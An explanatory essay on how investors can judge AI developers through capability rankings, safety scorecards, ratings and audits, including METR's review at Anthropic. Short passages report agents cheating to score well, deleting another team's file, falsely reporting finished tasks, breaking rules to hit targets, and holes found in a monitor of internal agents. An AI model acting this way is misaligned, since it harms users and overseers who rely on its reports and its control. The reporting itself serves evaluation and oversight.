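Few investors can test an AI model themselves, but they can consult capability rankings, which order models by how well they do useful work, and safety scorecards. Investors valued the company behind the best-known capability ranking at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Most safety scorecards come from non-profit groups.

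### How capability rankings work

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, formerly called LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the original procedure. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that model A beats model B as

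P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. Distinguishing a 10-point lead from chance takes about 4,600 votes comparing the two models directly.

Arena can also correct for voters' biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, some votes collected in 2026 favoured whichever answer appeared on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to its calculation for each bias.

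In June 2026 Arena began to rank AI agents using records of real work instead of votes. Arena assigns a model at random to each session and compares results such as whether the user approved the work and whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Because the assignment is random, differences between models should not come from differences between their users. Choosing what to count has been difficult. Until September, one measure gave an agent credit only for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes received no credit. In October Arena corrected a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors, and many models moved up or down in the ranking.

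Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. One of the tests gives models realistic office tasks and scores the models on a scale like Arena's. In early June 2026, the company's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, which implies that Claude would win about two in three contests between them.

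Financial firms read these rankings. The Japanese bank MUFG reprinted one in its weekly AI bulletin (*ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models*, 2026), and Artificial Analysis lists J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve among the institutions that cite its work. TechCrunch reported that Arena's rankings influence funding (*The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*). Nobody seems to have measured how much a higher ranking is worth.

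### How developers can game a ranking

Arena lets developers test unreleased models on its site under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could withdraw the scores they didn't like. One company tested 27 versions before a launch.

Testing many versions and publishing only the best score can raise a company's score even if the versions are equally good. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The advantage should fade if Arena counts only votes cast after the release, but by then the company will already have had the publicity. Testing many versions may also help a company find the one that voters like best, which may not be the most capable.

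LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several figures from its critics, who were led by researchers at Cohere, a company whose models compete in the ranking. The critics had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and LMArena put them at 40.9%. LMArena also denied that private testing could add 100 points to a score, on the grounds that the numbers behind that claim did not come from its site. It did not deny that private testing took place. The software developer Simon Willison noted that users liked the policy because they enjoy trying models early, but that the amount of testing still surprised him.

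Fixed tests have a different weakness, because developers can train models on the questions or close copies of them. Artificial Analysis responded by giving private tests more weight in the October 2026 version of its index, according to Simplify's *Artificial Analysis*. Private questions are harder to train for, but investors then have to trust the tester.

### What investors have paid for the rankers

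Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its price has risen with its sales:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | none | |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million | $57 |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million | under $31 |

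Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* calculated the January multiple and put those of two other AI data companies, Mercor and Scale AI, at around 20, so investors were paying an unusually high price for Arena. The venture firm Felicis, which co-led the January round, called Arena the most reliable "real-world signal of capability". A partner at another backer, Andreessen Horowitz, told LMArena that the future of AI was about reliability, so at least one investor was considering more than capability.

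Arena announced the Alignment Index, its first ranking of agents' behaviour, together with the October funding. The index tracks whether agents take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) attributes the investment to demand from companies choosing between models. The index may have helped, but Arena's revenue had more than tripled since January while its valuation had not quite doubled, so there is no sign that investors paid a premium for the index.

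Arena's customers include the developers it ranks, a conflict of interest that credit rating agencies share. Sacra reports that Arena's revenue grows with the amount of testing a customer buys. Arena could lose business if a developer is unhappy, but it also has a reason to stay credible, because a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to its customers.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed scorecard for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It says that competition may reward profit over safety, and it publishes the Index to create reputational pressure for safety. The institute released the fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July and still listed it as current at the beginning of December.

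Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a former research director at the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
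| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

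An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, and so on down to 0 for an F. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test models before release and how well the company protects whistleblowers, but the experts decided how much weight to give each one.

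Most of the indicators cover what a company does or discloses. Only four are sets of benchmark results for its models, and all four are among the nine indicators under current harms. If the experts had weighted those nine equally, the benchmarks would have made up about 7% of the overall score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores are not a certification of how safely a model performs in use.

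The evidence covered the period up to June 3 and came from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's rating directly, because it counts as one of the indicators and gives the experts more evidence to credit.

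The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. It has almost no information on some important matters, such as how much companies spend to prevent theft of their models. Company culture is hard to observe, and benchmarks miss harms such as suicides that families attribute to chatbots.

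Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own policy views. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Investors may weigh these factors differently. For example, the Index gives credit for legal structures that put safety before profit, while PitchBook's analysts listed this kind of control among OpenAI's disadvantages.

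Small differences in the scores mean little. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud could easily be due to which experts graded which domains. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is more reliable. If all seven experts had graded every domain, a single expert could have produced that lead only by grading Anthropic nearly three full letter grades above OpenAI in every domain while the other six graded the two companies equally.

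Even the leaders did badly in absolute terms. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

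### Policies, disclosure and behaviour

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the risk management that companies describe in their published safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest in its 2025 ratings, with 35%. A company can improve its rating by writing a better policy, whether or not it follows that policy. SaferAI also supplied indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index, so agreement between the two gives investors weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would.

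Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, awarding up to 100 points for publishing facts about a model's training data, computing power, risks and use. A developer that published poor safety results would earn the same points as one that published good ones. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies between those dates.

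AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, measures how models respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and child abuse. The first full version, in December 2024, sent each model 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard and used other AI models to judge the replies. The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules, and no model in the first round achieved it. With about 1,000 prompts for each hazard, a model with no failures on one hazard would show only that its failure rate there was below about 1 in 330.

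Two newer trackers test agents, whose mistakes can do more damage than a bad reply. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on one that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker measures, among other things, how often an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

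Arena released the other on December 3. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) explains that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open models working in a sealed environment. On average the models complied 15% of the time, from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The MiniMax model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If its failures had been spread randomly across requests, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others. In 29.5% of cases a model eventually refused but had already taken some action, which a test that read only the final reply would have missed.

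A company can rank very differently depending on what a scorecard measures. The AI Safety Index failed DeepSeek, largely because it has no published safety framework or governance structure. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which grades models on tests derived partly from the EU's AI Act, gave DeepSeek V3.2 a B (73 out of 100), the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index, but its best model was only sixth in Arena's Alignment Index, behind several of OpenAI's, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These results are compatible, since the scorecards measure different things. An investor worried about lawsuits over a model's mistakes would want the behavioural tests, but would learn more from a company's governance about whether it would delay a dangerous model.

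### Safetywashing

Some tests described as safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) statistically combined dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into a single capability score for each model, then calculated how closely a range of safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model with no new safety work and present its higher scores as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing. Tomei and colleagues use the word more broadly, for companies that only look careful.

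The way a benchmark calculates its score can cause the problem. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One model says it is 90% sure of every answer and is right 90% of the time. A weaker one says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both judge themselves perfectly. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

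first model: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

second model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A lower Brier score is better, and a model can get a lower score just by knowing more, which makes it appear more honest about its limits. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score was strongly correlated with capability, while a measure that compares only confidence with accuracy was much less correlated with it.

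Scores on some safety benchmarks were largely uncorrelated with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The researchers recommended that anyone publishing a safety benchmark report how closely its scores correlate with capability.

Later tests give mixed evidence on whether safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. FeedBagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* summarises a study of 12 leading models in 40 scenarios, where an agent could meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models, had the highest rate, so this benchmark measures something other than capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour in longer conversations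 designed to put them under pressure, and models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. This could mean that good behaviour is a single underlying quality, or that capable models do better at everything. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the results with capability scores.

A safetywashed benchmark is presented as a measure of safety but mostly measures general capability. An investor who pays more for a higher score on one is therefore paying for capability a second time, and the developer learns that it can satisfy investors by making its next model bigger.

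### ESG ratings

Many funds already choose or weight their shares by ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Ceccarelli and Wang used these ratings in their study of ChatGPT's launch. The three best-known agencies, MSCI, Sustainalytics and ISS, do not appear to publish a separate score for AI safety. In 2025, MSCI rated technology companies on issues including privacy and data security, and Sustainalytics had a similar category and another for the management of products. A model that behaves badly could lower its company's rating in these categories, most likely after the press reported an incident.

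Even an AI safety category might not capture harm to third parties, because MSCI's ratings measure how well a company manages risks to its own finances. The same standard, called financial materiality, lets companies leave most social harms out of their filings. The agencies also concentrate on companies with listed shares or bonds, and the two leading AI developers had neither until 2026.

The agencies often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies, including MSCI and Sustainalytics. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings is above 0.9, partly because both agencies are trying to predict a definite event, default.

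Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, where agencies assess the same quality using different indicators. Another 38% came from scope, where one agency covers a subject that another omits, and only 6% came from the weights that agencies give to each subject. The researchers also found that an agency with a high opinion of a company overall tended to rate it higher on individual subjects.

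AI scorecards have the same problems. They differ in scope, since the Index covers whistleblowing and AILuminate doesn't. EuroSafeAI and the Index both consider how DeepSeek's models behave but use different tests. Agreeing on weights would do little to reconcile the ratings. Disagreement weakens a company's incentive to spend money on safety, because the same work may raise one rating and leave another unchanged.

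### Index scores and valuations

Investors have mostly valued the better-graded companies more highly. Google, Meta and Alibaba have too many other businesses for their share prices to reveal much about their AI, but five of the other developers can be compared by valuations of their own:

| Company | Index score, summer 2026 | Valuation | Date of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | $965 billion | May 2026 |
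| OpenAI | 2.28 | $840 billion | February 2026 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | about $7 billion | January 2026 |
| xAI | 0.65 | $250 billion | February 2026 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | about $14 billion | September 2025 |

The companies rank in the same order by score and by valuation, except for the Chinese developer Z.ai, which scored higher than xAI and Mistral but was worth less than either when it listed in Hong Kong. Its share price has changed daily since then, so the match could be closer or looser on another date. Two random rankings of five companies would match at least this closely about 12% of the time, so the pattern could be due to chance. Sales also explain the order of the three highest valuations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion. OpenAI's was $20 billion at the time of its valuation,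 and xAI's was $3.2 billion.

Capability could produce both the high price and the good grade. A company with a strong model attracts money, which it can use to hire safety researchers, pay outside testers and write long reports, all of which count towards its Index grade. The comparison is also limited because the institute chose the nine companies partly by Arena's capability ranking of April 11, so a careful company with a mediocre model had little chance of inclusion. A researcher would need such companies to separate the influence of capability from that of safety.

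More data would help less than one might expect. If safety grades and capability had a correlation of 0.9 across companies, the uncertainty about the price of safety alone would grow by a factor of

1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3

A researcher would need more than five times as many companies to get the same precision as if the two were unrelated, and there aren't that many frontier developers.

Changes over time offer some evidence that the grades don't drive valuations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, when the company's latest funding round had valued it at $61.5 billion. A year later its score was 2.66 and its valuation was nearly 16 times as high. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while its valuation rose by about two-thirds. Investors plainly had other reasons to pay so much more. A flat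 score could conceal real improvement, though, because the experts may have expected more of companies as their models became more powerful.

An event study of a new edition of the Index would be a better test, now that Anthropic's shares trade daily. The effect on the share price might be small even if investors cared about the grade, because the Index relies mostly on public documents they could already have read.

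### Has anyone tied money to a safety grade?

No fund, lender or share index appears to use the AI Safety Index, or any similar grade, to decide how much to invest or what interest to charge. The nearest examples are a coalition of investors and a few small venture funds. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large technology companies, organised the coalition, which since 2022 has pressed companies without published AI principles to adopt some. Its members use a rating to decide which companies to talk to, and companies can easily supply a statement of principles. The venture funds, such as the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund that Geoff Ralston launched in 2025, choose start-ups because they work on safety, without relying on an outside body's grades.

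Lenders could tie an AI company's interest rate to its safety rating, as banks have done with sustainability ratings. In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed a €1 billion loan with a group of banks, at an interest rate that would fall if the company's Sustainalytics rating improved and rise if it worsened. If the lenders who hold Anthropic's $4.4 billion of junior debt had agreed to cut the rate by 0.1 percentage points for a better safety grade, earning that grade would save Anthropic $4.4 million a year. That would pay for some extra testing but would hardly influence a decision to delay a major model.

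The AI Safety Index would be awkward to write into such a contract. The experts choose their own weights and their individual grades stay secret, so a borrower whose grade fell would have grounds to dispute the higher interest. A contract based on a behavioural test with fixed rules would be easier to enforce, but the borrower could train its model to pass the test. The lender would want hidden questions, a tester the borrower didn't pay, and a way to confirm that the tested model was the one customers were using.

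## Can audits make safety claims credible to investors?

Organizations that produce safety scorecards mostly have to rely on what companies publish. Auditors can usually see private records as well. They check a company's claims against a stated standard and sign an opinion on whether the claims are supported.

Access to the test logs lets an auditor see every run, which makes it harder for a company to report only its best result. With a stated standard, readers know what the auditor looked for and can compare companies' results. By signing, the auditor puts its own money and reputation at risk. Under US securities law, buyers of shares can sue an accountant, or another expert who agreed to be named in the prospectus, if that person's opinion there turns out to be materially false. A safety auditor with that much to lose would have reason to turn away a careless developer, which would make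 its signature a costly signal in Spence's sense.

Lenders seem to reward audited accounts. Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, found that private American companies with audited accounts paid about 0.69 percentage points less interest than similar companies without them. Part of the gap could arise because healthier companies may be more willing to hire an auditor. But Minnis also found that lenders gave audited figures more weight when setting the rate. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI safety audits.

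### Certifying the management system

The most established standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures the company uses to govern its AI. The company hires a certification body, which reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

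A certificate shows an investor that named people are responsible for assessing risks and that the company keeps records and corrects faults it finds. It sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave. A developer whose model fails once in 100 requests could hold the same certificate as one whose model fails once in a million. A certificate also does little to distinguish the leading suppliers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold certificates for some of their AI services. AIUC-1, a newer standard tied to insurance, adds regular tests of the product itself.

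### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has a more ambitious plan. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outside audits for frontier models (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder put AVERI's initial funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors use deep access to private information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm if it is stolen or used internally, even if no customer uses it. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

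They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, depend less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

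An investor could therefore read a clean opinion at the first level as "we found no problem in what the company gave us". That opinion may also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A lender with a five-year loan would need repeated audits.

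Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain if auditing grows. The contributors call for a body to oversee auditors, similar to the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### An examination from scope to finding

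METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the nearest thing so far to a deep audit of a frontier developer. It began with Anthropic's public claim in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less firm in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR could check the claim against a stated standard, the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy, though Anthropic had written that standard itself.

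According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It also measured the pace of progress with a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

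METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

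The public could not follow all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up its rivals. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

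The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, which is part of what shareholders paid for, but leave shareholders dependent on METR's judgment. Shareholders still learned that Anthropic's public wording had been more reassuring than its private analysis, which no scorecard based on public documents could have revealed.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figure would have been unusually useful to investors, because spending computing power on safety is a costly signal. If a company can steer an examiner away from a question, the examiner is in a weaker position than a financial auditor, who can refuse to sign if the client withholds financial records.

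### Independence without a fee

METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It depends on that access somewhat as an accountant depends on a client's fee, since the company can stop providing it.

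METR's record is the best answer to Gyges. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later, so at least one harsh review did not end the relationship. This is only one case, and Anthropic may tolerate criticism more easily from an evaluator whose findings it can redact.

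*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the business they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and could easily survive losing one client, but the office that does the work may still depend on that client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of the Houston office that checked its accounts.

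### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

Credit ratings offer a cleaner test because the agencies changed who paid them at different times. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid. The increase came in bonds that were likely to earn S&P larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter.

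The worst rating failures involved mortgage securities before 2008. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. That alone doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, since many people who earned no fees also misjudged the housing market. Griffin and Tang (2012) found stronger evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a study of 916 bundles of debt. A leading agency had often overridden its own model to give more of a bundle the top rating. Bundles that did badly in the model got the largest adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

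Even if every agency is honest, issuers can also inflate their ratings by approaching several agencies and publishing only the best result, as developers could with their scores on Arena. If three examiners make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 8.5 points too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that the problem grows with complexity, because honest raters disagree more about assets that are hard to assess. The safety of a frontier model is especially hard to assess. Issuers still pay the big agencies for ratings, including the agencies that banks have been lobbying to give Anthropic an investment-grade rating.

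### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how to fix such conflicts comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

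The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

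Under the old system, readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

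These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a reader could trust a clean report. The estimate assumes that every plant the auditors reported as over the limit really was, and that the 80% fall in false reports applied equally to airborne particles.

| For every 100 plants | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly within the limit | 41 | 41 |
| Over the limit, but reported as within it | 52 | about 10 |
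| Chance that a plant with a clean report was truly within the limit | 44% | 80% |

Someone who knew only that 41% of plants complied would have learned almost nothing from a plant's clean report under the old system, but under the new system a clean report would have nearly doubled their confidence that the plant complied.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient examiner. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few teams able to examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. But even with a random draw among four qualified teams, pleasing a developer wouldn't help a team win its next contract, provided the teams had no ties to the company. Developers would object to handing secrets to a team they hadn't chosen, so the draw would need strict confidentiality rules.

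Pooled fees look affordable. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year, which would cost around $260,000 at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $1.7 million, enough for six such assessments. The obstacle is more likely political. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to complex securities, but the SEC never introduced one.

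Repeat checks may work better for AI than they did for factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so a second reading can differ from an honest first one. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model and the test prompts, so another team can rerun the test. If an auditor has falsified 20 out of 100 results, a second team that repeats 10 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one false result. Judgments, such as whether a bottleneck will slow progress, are harder to repeat, but a second team with the same clearance could at least see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

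Duflo and colleagues tested their changes mainly as a package, so it is unclear which would work alone. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could close them down. Honest audits of AI companies may change little unless a regulator, lender or customer acts on the results.

### The Illinois law

Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Similar laws in California and New York do not require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

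Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law requires some AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The requirement applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI are far above the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue when investors valued it at $32 billion, would be below it.

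Illinois SB 315 requires each large developer to write and publish a framework covering how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems, governs itself, uses outside evaluators and handles the risks of models it uses internally. The auditor checks whether the company does what the law and its framework require. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting a process to demonstrating that it works as intended. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the Act's rules on auditors' access, their reports and the publication of results, under which investors should receive some account of each audit.

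A company with a modest framework will pass an audit more easily than one that makes demanding promises. Investors would need to read the framework alongside the audit result and watch for developers that weaken their promises before 2028. The law also leaves the developer to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did.

Making audits compulsory also removes a useful signal. Britain freed many private companies from compulsory financial audits in 2004. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, found that companies that kept their audits tended to get better credit ratings afterwards, while those that dropped them tended to get worse ones. Lenders had learned something from each company's choice. Once every large AI developer has to hire an auditor, investors can learn only from what the auditors find, so they would learn very little from a published result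 that amounts to "complied".

### Auditing without an accepted test

Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against, but AI has no agreed test of safe behaviour. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing is premature for that reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its models, even unintentionally, to do well on existing tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Scientists could then check the investigators' reasoning, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly investigators.

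Her objection is strong against auditors who certify that a model is safe, but weaker against audits of a company's procedures. Knight Capital's software release failed because a technician did not copy new code to one of eight servers and nobody reviewed the work. An auditor could have discovered the lack of review by asking who checks each release, without any theory of how trading software fails.

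Frontier developers have gaps of this kind too. Bot Mutiny reports a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A follow-up audit could settle this without anyone having to agree on how to measure a model's intentions.

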